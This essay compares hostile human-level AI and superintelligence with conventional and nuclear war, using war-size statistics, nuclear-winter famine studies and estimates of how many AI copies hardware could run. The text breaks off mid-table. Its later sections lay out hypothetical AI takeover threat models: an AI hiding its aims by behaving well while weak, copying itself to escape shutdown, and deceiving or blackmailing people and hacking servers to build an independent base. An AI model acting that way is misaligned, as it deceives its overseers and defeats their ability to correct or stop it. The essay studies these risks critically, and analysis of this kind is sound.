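# Would hostile human-level AI be as dangerous as war, and does superintelligence change the answer?

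## What exactly is being compared?

Researchers who study global catastrophic risks, events that could kill a large share of humanity, ask whether a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) would be as dangerous as war. The simplest version of the question compares an AI no cleverer than a capable person with a conventional world war, of the kind that killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and with a nuclear exchange between major powers. This AI could write, program, plan and negotiate about as well as a good professional at a desk, and it would pursue goals that conflict with human survival. A further question is whether the answer changes once the AI is far cleverer than any human.

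Two people can agree on the facts and still give opposite answers because they understand the question differently. "Hostile human-level AI" could mean a lone program on a rented server or ten million copies of it, and "dangerous" could refer to how many people a threat would kill or how hard it would be to stop.

### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the intellectual work a capable person could do from a computer. That work includes drafting a contract, finding a flaw in a program, persuading a supplier by email and hiring a bricklayer, but not laying the bricks.

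The term "human-level AI" describes how well a system works but not how much work it can do. A capable person takes about twenty years to raise and train, works one shift a day and can't be in two places, while a program can run in as many copies as the available computers allow. The term may therefore refer to one worker or to a workforce larger than any government's, and an estimate of the danger means little unless it specifies how many copies are running.

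"Human-level" also leaves speed unspecified. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for general readers, illustrates this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year. AlphaGo used about one two-hundredth of the computing power of the fastest supercomputer of the time. Suppose an AI with Einstein's abilities ran on AlphaGo's hardware and made one great discovery every five years. On the supercomputer, it would think the same thoughts 200 times faster and make a great discovery every week or so. This speedup applies only where thinking is the bottleneck, since the AI would still have to wait as long as anyone else for the result of a drug trial or a shipment of parts.

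Machine skills are also uneven. The FAQ imagines a scale of intelligence with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200, with the caveat that IQ does not really work like that. AI has not advanced evenly along such a scale. In 2016, according to the FAQ, no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. According to a later editor's note, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 outscored 89% of people on the SAT, the law school admission test and the bar exam. As of December 2026, AI systems exceed experts in parts of mathematics and software but still fail at some tasks that people find easy. "Human-level" is therefore not a single point on a scale, and the pattern of skills matters more than the average when comparing threats. An AI that programs better than anyone but cannot reliably manage a building site would be a serious danger to computer networks,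 but a much smaller one wherever an attack required a new factory.

### Unfriendly AI

Unfriendly AI, or "hostile AI", is AI whose goals conflict with human survival or human control, whether or not it bears ill will. Its opposite is "Friendly AI", the name that researchers at the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit, gave to AI whose design would guarantee its safety.

A harmless-looking goal can be enough to make an AI dangerous, even without ill will. In 2010 a participant on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, described a program whose task is to ensure that the universe contains 100 more paperclips than when it started. It makes the paperclips in a moment, but it can never be certain that nobody will destroy one, so it keeps building defences around them from any available material, including people. A sceptic in the same discussion argued that engineers who could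 specify a paperclip precisely enough for a machine to improve at making them could surely also specify when to stop. The reply was that the limits are harder to specify, and that programmers routinely release software that does almost, but not exactly, what they intended.

The definition leaves out an AI that does harm on a person's orders. If a dictator uses an obedient AI to plan an invasion, the harm counts mostly as war. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an unfriendly AI might recruit people, and people might release an AI they cannot control.

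### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with other people. The definition does not depend on what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. These can do things no individual can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and they do worse than a single human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

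In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the idea into three forms, which a reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any thinking system that now exists. It does best on problems that split into parts.
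- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, as people can do things that other animals cannot.

The guide illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with a search for a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed would. Bostrom expected that each form could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same results in the long run.

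These definitions overlap with human-level AI more than the two names suggest. A human-level program run a thousand times faster becomes a speed superintelligence, though a person could have had all its ideas. Ten million copies might amount to a collective superintelligence or to something like a very large company, which Bostrom's earlier definition rules out, depending on how well the copies work together. One reader of the guide doubted that greater numbers produce greater capability, because by that reader's count, significant scientific advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. If that is right, the fall reflects how hard the remaining problems are and gives little guidance on how well many minds can cooperate.

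So the dispute over whether superintelligence changes the answer is partly about labels. Writers who count a fast, numerous population of human-level AIs as superintelligent will find human-level AI fairly tame and superintelligence alarming, while those who count the same population as human-level will find human-level AI dangerous already. Only the quality form of superintelligence clearly adds something beyond a greater amount of human-level thought, and it is also the hardest form to describe in advance.

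The word "intelligence" is ambiguous. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's failure to discuss the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his book's argument, and identifies three quite different conceptions of it in the book. This matters here because a machine might be intelligent in the sense of solving hard problems but not in the sense of getting its way in the world, so an argument that establishes the first needs a further step to conclude the second.

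### Outcomes, and four senses of "as dangerous"

Writers on AI risk often move between three outcomes as if they were one:

- A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity. Where a forecast needs a number, 10% is a convenient threshold, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths.
- Extinction is the death of every human being.
- Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without mass death.

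Extinction is always a catastrophe, but humans could be disempowered without either one happening. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes the threat as AI systems "disempowering humans entirely", and by defeat he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Only the killing would show up in a death toll. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people but leave the survivors in charge of what remained.

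"As dangerous as war" can mean four things. The most natural meaning is that as many people would die if the event happened. By that measure, a threat that could kill everyone is more dangerous than any war that leaves survivors, however unlikely the threat is.

Probability is separate from severity, and people who ask which danger deserves more attention usually want a combination of the two. The simplest is the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a war has a 5% chance of happening this century and would kill 400 million people, while a hostile AI has a 0.25% chance and would kill all 8 billion. The expected toll is 20 million in both cases. Because the AI is twenty times as deadly and the war is twenty times as likely, two people can accept the same numbers and still disagree about which is more dangerous.

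Expected deaths don't measure whether a catastrophe can be reversed. Germany and Japan lay in ruins in 1945 and were rich countries again within a generation. People can rebuild if enough of them survive with enough knowledge and farmland, but extinction leaves no one to do so. Permanent disempowerment would also be irreversible, even if it killed no one. People who care mainly about the long-run future will rank it close to extinction, but those more concerned with saving lives this century may not.

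The last sense is whether the threat adapts to defence. War is hard to defend against because governments and armies adapt, even though a warhead in flight and the soot from a burning city do not. But governments and armies adapt at human speed, and their members get tired, fear for their own lives and sometimes negotiate. An AI could look for a way around each defence without any of these limits.

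In a 2010 debate on LessWrong, one participant argued that it was a mistake to go through an AI's possible weapons one at a time and show that each would fail, like securing a computer by patching only the holes that attackers had already found. Chimpanzees who listed the ways humans might harm them, the participant argued, would have missed nearly all of the real ones. The opponent objected that nobody could ever refute such an argument, since there might always be another method that nobody had thought of. When pressed, the first participant conceded that if no one could find a single case where superior intelligence helped an attacker, that would count as evidence against the danger.

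The concession seems right, and the chimpanzee argument is weaker for human-level AI than for superintelligence. An AI about as intelligent as a capable person will mostly come up with ideas that capable people have also had. Its advantage would have to come from speed, numbers and persistence, which are easier to estimate than unknown inventions.

### Where the dispute came from

Much of this argument took shape in the autumn of 2010. Ben Goertzel led work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. He had also held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. On 29 October, after commenters told him his project might kill everyone, he published a blog post titled *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the belief that building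 advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety is highly likely to end the human race.

Goertzel had found no careful statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it from four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them. The third is that an AI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, in what he called a "hard takeoff", and people will have little hope of stopping it. The fourth is that a hard takeoff will probably produce an AI with no respect for humanity's right to exist unless it begins from a provably safe design. He thought the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. Human values had changed many times and looked robust to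 him, and he expected the path to a hard takeoff to be gradual enough for researchers to learn from early, weak systems.

He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and objected only to concluding from this that it was likely to. He was "a lot more worried" about malicious people using early AGI for mass destruction, and he thought advanced AGI might be humanity's best protection against other dangerous technologies.

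The argument on LessWrong soon turned to whether an AI has to improve itself to be dangerous. Sceptics thought the rest of the argument depended on runaway self-improvement, which they doubted. Some of their opponents readily gave up that premise. One wrote that simple copying could be enough to wipe out every PC on the internet or crash the world economy by accident, and that human-level intelligence can already do such things. This moved the debate from superintelligence to human-level AI, where the comparison with war begins. It also lowered the stakes, since a crashed economy is much less severe than extinction. Another participant questioned whether the risk from a runaway AI was greater than the risks from world war and resource shortages.

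Goertzel had listed Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. Four years later, Bostrom's book brought the comparison with weapons to a wide audience. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom argued in the book that true AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a danger can be unlikely and still be worse than nuclear war if it happens.

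The comparison reached governments and newspapers on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The center's introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the text was kept short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

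The press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the one people signed. A signatory could believe that extinction from AI is much less likely than nuclear war and still want both on the list of global priorities. The signed statement is only one sentence long. It gives no probability or date, and it doesn't distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence.

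## How much harm do nuclear and conventional wars do?

The Second World War killed 60 to 75 million people, including deaths from hunger and disease. That was about 3% of a world population of 2.3 billion. The First World War killed 15 to 22 million, or about 1% of the world's population at the time. Neither reached the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, though a war that killed 3% of today's population would kill nearly 250 million people.

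### How large can a war get?

A future war could kill more people than either world war did. In the 1940s the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, a distribution in which huge events are rare but much more common than the sizes of typical events would suggest. The probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to 1/x^α, where the constant α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger.

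*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the record fits a power law with α at about 1.53. Among these wars, the chance of more than x battle deaths is proportional to 1/x^0.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would stand 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A sample of a few thousand of these people would give a poor estimate of their average height, and two centuries of wars give a similarly poor estimate of the average size of a war.

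Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. They found such a heavy tail that the average toll looks infinite unless deaths are capped at the number of people alive. With the cap, they estimated that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) compares three collections of conflict deaths and finds exponents between 1.54 and 1.64, close to those for earthquakes and wildfires. The three collections cover many of the same wars, though, so they are weaker evidence of the pattern than three independent samples would be.

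Clauset estimates that, if the risk of war has stayed constant since 1823, the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War is 43% per century. He measures size by battle deaths, which were 16.6 million in that war, roughly a quarter of its total deaths. The estimate is fragile because only one of the 95 wars in his data was that large.

Many scholars also think the risk has fallen since 1945. From 1940 to 2003, a war with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began every 12.8 years on average, compared with every 6.2 years before that. But when Clauset simulated wars with the risk held constant, 62% of the simulations produced a period at least that quiet. The record is too short to confirm a decline or rule one out, and the peace would have to last until about 2100 before the record alone could show that the risk had changed. Clauset accepts that other evidence points to a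 real decline, including research on how alliances and trade discourage war.

So nobody can rule out a conventional war larger than any so far. However, the power law doesn't explain how a war would become that deadly, and it's hard to describe how armies with conventional weapons would kill a tenth of humanity. Nuclear weapons could kill that many people, and in the largest estimates most of the deaths come from hunger.

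### From detonation to famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion can set fire to materials kilometres away, and the blast wave breaks buildings open and starts more fires. Under the right conditions, these fires merge into a firestorm with a single rising column of smoke. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the conditions, which researchers derived from the mass fires of the Second World War: a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the structures alight at once, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground, and light winds. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain.

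Burning cities give off soot. Rain and other processes remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) found that sunlight heats the soot and lifts it high into the stratosphere. They therefore projected years of cooling from only 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, which carry less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal. As the soot dims the sunlight, the land cools, rainfall declines and harvests shrink.

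A 2022 study led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University followed this chain through to famine. CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* summarises the results. Xia's team used a climate model to calculate how the soot from six possible wars would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also a target. The table gives soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

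| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

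In the smallest war, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest war, crop calories fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years, and farmland cools by up to 14.8°C. By comparison, the global average temperature during the last ice age was about 5°C lower than today.

The last two columns overlap somewhat, because Xia's team did not subtract people killed by the bombs before estimating how many would go hungry. The famine figures cover only the countries studied, which had 6.7 billion people in 2010, so 5.3 billion is about 80% of their population.

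### How much of the famine could people prevent?

The famine figures depend on how people react. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade would stop, that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country would give a survival ration to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest. They left out new crops, greenhouses and other emergency measures.

The tolls of the smaller wars depend heavily on the assumption about trade. Even without war or cooling, ending the food trade in 2010 would have left about 5% of people without enough home-grown food. If countries shared food evenly, the harvest after the 5 Tg war could feed everyone. The 47 Tg harvest would also be enough if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock and wasted nothing. The toll of 2.5 billion for an India–Pakistan war therefore depends partly on how badly countries are assumed to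 cooperate. At 150 Tg, ordinary farming would produce too little to feed everyone even if countries shared.

In 2024 Rivers and colleagues modelled continued trade combined with fast, large-scale changes in food production, and concluded that people could prevent many of the famine deaths, potentially all of them. The candidate foods include seaweed, greenhouse vegetables, hardier crops moved to new regions, and protein from microbes grown in tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets from such foods after a war that produces 150 Tg of soot, but treats the damage to industry, energy and trade as a major uncertainty.

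Politics may be a bigger obstacle to feeding survivors than biology. During the rice crisis of 2007–08, a far smaller shock, trade restrictions spread from country to country. A nuclear war would also cut supplies of fertiliser and pesticide, which farmers would need more than ever. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise food prices sharply and bring down water and power systems far from any blast, when people most needed their governments. Xia's figures are best read as the result of little adaptation and no trade, and the Rivers result as what exceptional cooperation might achieve, but nobody knows which is closer to how countries would behave.

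### The dispute over soot

All of this assumes that burning cities would put several million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) disputes that. The researchers, mainly from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first nuclear weapons were designed, simulated the same 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and significant effects on global temperature ended within five years.

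They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres up, as earlier researchers had done, and got similar cooling. The two sides therefore largely agree about how soot affects the climate but disagree about the fires that would produce it.

Hess explains that the Los Alamos team was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target, so it modelled a suburb of Atlanta with roughly 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. Robock and two colleagues objected that this was less than a tenth of the fuel in any of the Indian and Pakistani urban areas they had studied, and too little for a firestorm. They also objected to the simulation's dry, stable air, which left out the extra lift smoke gets when moisture condenses. The simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, while Hiroshima's burned for many hours.

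Reisner's team responded with new simulations. Raising the fuel to 4 grams, the firestorm threshold, only doubled the soot. Raising it to 72 grams multiplied the soot by only about six, because an intense fire runs short of oxygen. But six times 3.7 Tg is about 22 Tg, far more than the 5 Tg in the original scenario, so the oxygen limit alone doesn't show that the original scenario overstated the soot. The team also argued that its first simulations had overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100, because they treated all the burnt fuel as soot, and that concrete buildings would collapse into rubble that smoulders without feeding a firestorm. Tests of whether modern building materials burn were under way when Hess wrote.

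Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another US national laboratory, got both answers from one set of models in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. When 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre, the soot soon disappeared and had no effect on the global climate. With 16 grams per square centimetre and 100 simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and reduced sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. This is good evidence that the climate effect depends on how much of a modern city would burn, which is still poorly known. It also suggests that both sides may have overstated their case.

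Both camps' work calls for caution. Independent researchers cannot easily obtain the Los Alamos code and data to check the results. Most studies that predict severe cooling come from a small group of scientists and share the same underlying simulations. The published dispute is mainly about a regional war, whereas a war between the United States and Russia would burn many more cities with larger weapons. However, Reisner reported in 2019 that recent simulations of a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles or Chicago had also failed to produce a firestorm.

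### Why the National Academies gave no death toll

Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the whole chain. Their 2025 report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, sets out four scenarios for future modelling: 2,000 warheads between major powers, 400 in a moderate exchange, 150 between regional powers, and a single detonation. The largest uses fewer than half as many weapons as Xia's largest war. The committee thought countries were more likely to fire about half their arsenals than all of them, which some earlier studies had assumed.

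The committee gave no death toll for any scenario. It ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It was cautious mainly because uncertainty accumulates with each step of the calculation. Estimating famine deaths requires estimates of the number of weapons, the fuel, the soot, the height the soot reaches, the cooling, the harvests and the human response. If each of five steps could be wrong by a factor of two, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of 32. The committee thought the steps involving fires and human behaviour were the most uncertain. The National Academies concluded that researchers lack the data and models to link a particular war to precise effects on society. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists will publish its own assessment, the first UN study of this kind since 1988, for the General Assembly to consider in 2027.

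Estimates of direct deaths from nuclear war are firmer than estimates of indirect deaths, and range from tens of millions in a regional war to a few hundred million in a war between major powers. Even 360 million deaths would be less than 5% of today's population, so a nuclear war would probably cross the 10% threshold only if famine or other indirect effects killed more people than the bombs did. That could easily happen, and in the worst case indirect deaths would run to billions.

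### Why nuclear war would probably not cause extinction

Under Xia's largest estimate, about a billion people would survive, even if the direct deaths and the famine deaths didn't overlap. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to respond in time.

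Geography makes this difficult. The likely targets in a war between major powers are in the northern hemisphere, where the cooling would also do the most damage to farming. In Xia's simulations, Australia still had enough food after the largest war, because its wheat crop held up, and New Zealand suffered less than most countries. Both countries would probably have to cope with many refugees. Radioactive contamination would mainly affect soil and water near the explosions. The cooling would be worst in the first few years and last about a decade, so some communities would have to survive only until farming recovered.

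Nuclear arsenals have also shrunk. They peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give a recent total of about 12,500.

The case is strong but incomplete. Most nuclear-winter simulations stop after 15 or 20 years, and little modern research covers the effects on ecosystems. One study suggests that nuclear war could cause a mass extinction of other species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also warn that a war would severely weaken people's ability to deal with other threats. A pandemic that the world could normally contain might be much more dangerous to a few scattered, hungry populations. Extinction from a war followed by another disaster is therefore harder to rule out than extinction from the war alone.

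### What bounds a war?

A country can run out of weapons. The United States has about 5,200 warheads and Russia about 5,900. Making more takes factories, electricity and skilled workers, all of which a large nuclear war would destroy early on. Soot is limited too, because a city that has already burned has little fuel left.

The people fighting can also stop a war by surrendering, negotiating or overthrowing the leaders who want to continue, and they usually want something left to govern. In Clauset's data, 79% of wars ended within two years of starting. Japan announced its surrender less than a week after the second atomic bomb. Stopping is less likely to limit the harm of a nuclear war, however it began, because there may be so little time to do it. Xia's scenarios assume that all the weapons explode within a week, and leaders might find it very difficult to limit an exchange once it had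 started.

Finally, survivors can rebuild. Governments founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank around the end of the Second World War, and world trade then grew rapidly. But that war killed 3% of humanity, so the recovery from it is weak evidence that survivors could rebuild after a war that killed most people.

The Americas are a grimmer precedent. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. The survivors' descendants still live there, but colonists took most of their land, so survival did not guarantee people control of their future. Survivors of a nuclear war might also face stronger neighbours, but those neighbours would be people who needed food, could negotiate and had their own reasons to restore trade.

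## What could human-level AI do, alone or in many copies?

Governments fight wars with armies, weapons and factories they already control. A hostile AI running on one computer would have none of these. It would have the abilities of a capable person at a desk, plus a few advantages of being software.

Many capable people have wanted to rule the world, and none has succeeded. The essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* goes through the reasons they failed and considers whether each would also stop a single AI that understands the world and plans about as well as a person.

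### Why people don't take over the world

Most people don't want to take power. They think others should have a say, or they would rather relax than spend decades revising plans and fighting off rivals. The essayist removes this limit by assuming that the AI consistently pursues some goal, such as making paperclips, and never tires of it. Anyone who asks about a hostile AI already assumes much the same thing. But an AI could want power and still be bad at getting it. A commenter on a related essay, *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, points out that evolution favoured people who could plan for years to dominate others, while AI training may not favour that ability. An AI could therefore match people at programming but be much worse at scheming.

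Fear of failure holds back many people who want power, because they could lose their money, their freedom or their lives. An AI with no fear of death could still decide not to try because the odds were too poor. Suppose it wants paperclips, runs a factory that can make 100,000 of them this year, and knows that its engineers will shut it down in December. If a takeover would almost certainly fail, the AI can expect more paperclips from running the factory. The essayist expects AI systems to see that taking over would be useful long before they could do it, just as anyone can imagine owning every business in the world. A hostile AI might therefore behave well while it was weak. That would keep people safe for a while, but its good behaviour would be poor evidence of good intentions.

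An AI that could copy itself to other machines, with or without its owner's consent, would survive the loss of any one of them. Without copies, it might be easier to destroy than a person, since deleting a few files would be enough. Copying would also help it improve itself, because it could alter a copy, test it and throw it away, whereas nobody can back up a brain before trying to rewire it. Even so, a human-level AI would know no more about redesigning AI than good engineers do, so at first it would improve itself only about as fast as they could improve it.

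Competition would limit a human-level AI about as much as it limits people. If anyone could easily turn a business idea or a political opening into control of the world, someone would probably have done it by now. People who get far ahead have to share their gains with those who helped them, and everyone else taxes them or joins forces against them. An AI could start an online business as easily as anyone, but it would have no reason to expect above-average profits. By the time one human-level AI exists, there will probably be others pursuing the same opportunities.

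People also restrain each other through cooperation. Those who could seriously harm each other often settle for a share of what they want, because an attack might fail and they'll have to deal with each other again. This would probably restrain an AI less than it restrains people, because an AI would find it hard to strike such a bargain. Proposing a truce would reveal that it had considered attacking, which would give its owners a strong reason to switch it off at once. They also couldn't tell from its code whether it would keep its word.

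The essayist concludes that one human-level AI could be more or less dangerous than one person, depending on its circumstances, and that a small change could decide whether it escapes. Small groups without a state behind them have killed thousands at a time, but never millions. One copy with a hostile goal and an internet connection probably belongs in that range, far below a world war. The historical record is only somewhat reassuring, because hardly anyone who was able, charismatic and methodical has patiently tried to kill everyone. Some such people have tried to wipe out a particular group, as another commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* notes, and very few succeeded.

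### What Stalin had that an AI would lack

The individuals who have killed millions did it by taking control of a state. Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence. His colleagues saw him gathering power and could have jailed him, but they didn't. People might similarly fail to switch off an AI when it starts gathering power.

But Stalin had a lot of help. He was already General Secretary of the Communist Party, and he spent years making alliances and breaking them when it suited him. The party had seized the country's industry, and colleagues such as Leon Trotsky had handled the logistics of the civil war, so he didn't have to create an economy or an army. Dictators mostly take over institutions that millions of other people built and expect to continue. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that there is no post of "Dictator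 of Earth" to take over.

Becoming a dictator also takes luck. Another commenter doubted that even Vladimir Putin, starting again at 30 with the same resources, would reach the top more than once in 100 attempts. They imagined a would-be ruler facing a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of ending the attempt, and suggested that one of a thousand ambitious AIs might get past them all. On those figures, one AI would succeed about once in 23,000 tries, and a thousand independent AIs would have only about a 4% chance of producing even one success. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts would not be independent.

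A human-level AI that gained control of even one nuclear-armed country could still start a nuclear war. In that position, it would be about as dangerous as a human dictator with the same arsenal, but it would first have to take power.

One commenter suggested that human-level AI could become powerful if someone could make it completely loyal and then run many copies, because an organisation of loyal copies would not have the internal conflicts that dictators face. Dictators spend much of their effort stopping their own soldiers from stealing supplies, joining the enemy or overthrowing them. The organisation might need only enough copies to fill its critical posts.

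### Several hundred million copies

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that even if AI never becomes much cleverer than people, it could still defeat them by having enough copies to outnumber them.

Developers create an AI model by training it, which takes far more computation than running the finished model does. Once training ends, they can use the same chips to run copies. The number of copies that could run for a year is:

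copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Using figures from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy then uses 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.15 × 10^21 per year. The computation used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

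Karnofsky's estimate depends heavily on its inputs. His footnotes assume that human-level AI arrives around 2036, with a running cost a tenth of Cotra's central estimate and training compute ten times her central estimate of what would be available by then. Using her central estimates for both would give 3.2 million copies, a hundredth as many, though still more than the number of people in the US armed forces. Karnofsky replies that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give a higher figure than his, because human-level AI would arrive later and take more compute to train, leaving more chips to run it on.

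### From numbers to military force

Karnofsky supposes that AI systems everywhere, for whatever reason, coordinate to overthrow humanity, and describes how they could do it without inventing anything beyond human ability.

The copies would start by earning money. Each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. They could use their earnings to rent chips to run more copies, while some of them worked on reducing the computing power each copy needs. In time there might be billions of copies, with an economy as large as the human one.

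Until then, people could switch off the servers, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories safely. They might deceive or blackmail people into renting or buying it, or make honest offers, such as a promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Because the property would officially belong to a person, the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Or AIs that worked for a company might use flaws in its security to take over its servers, while its managers saw only signs of profitable work.

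From their headquarters, the AIs could buy more property, build military equipment, research biological weapons or break into enough computer systems to disable other people's weapons. Long before they could win a war, they might be able to do enough damage that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries. By then, people might know that the AIs wanted independence and had behaved badly, but not how large the threat was. When the AIs attacked, AI systems elsewhere would join them. People could shut those systems down, but their economies and armies might depend on them by then.

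Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that in revolutions, people often go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. He also doesn't think limiting human-level AI to a few copies would be safe. The researcher Carl Shulman describes a world with that limit as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because a single AI that broke into some servers and recruited a few people could start renting computers and multiplying.

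If every step worked, the result would be worse than any war so far, because people would permanently lose control of their future. People already take most of these steps. Criminals hide behind front companies, firms rent servers from strangers, and small states deter large ones. But the argument depends heavily on the premise of worldwide coordination, and rival AIs might expose or resist the plot. The steps also conflict, because the AIs need secrecy early on and huge numbers later. A few thousand copies might pass for a trading firm, but billions would use a large share of the world's chips and electricity, and the owners would notice.

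### Are there enough chips?

No known training run has come near 10^30 operations. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. The same amount of computing would run only about 160,000 of Karnofsky's copies for a year.

But developers could run copies on far more hardware than they use for any one training run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip. In theory, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion simple operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Multiplying the two figures and dividing by 10^14 gives 340 million copies, almost the same as Karnofsky's number. In practice, chips run well below their theoretical speed, so the true figure would be lower.

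In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) instead estimated capacity from forecasts of how many high-bandwidth memory chips manufacturers will ship from 2025 to 2027, because shortages of this memory limit the production of AI chips. They then calculated how many AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps) the resulting hardware could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for today's most capable models as 33 to 171 million agents at once. With cheaper models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*.

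| Hardware | Copies it could run |
|---|---|
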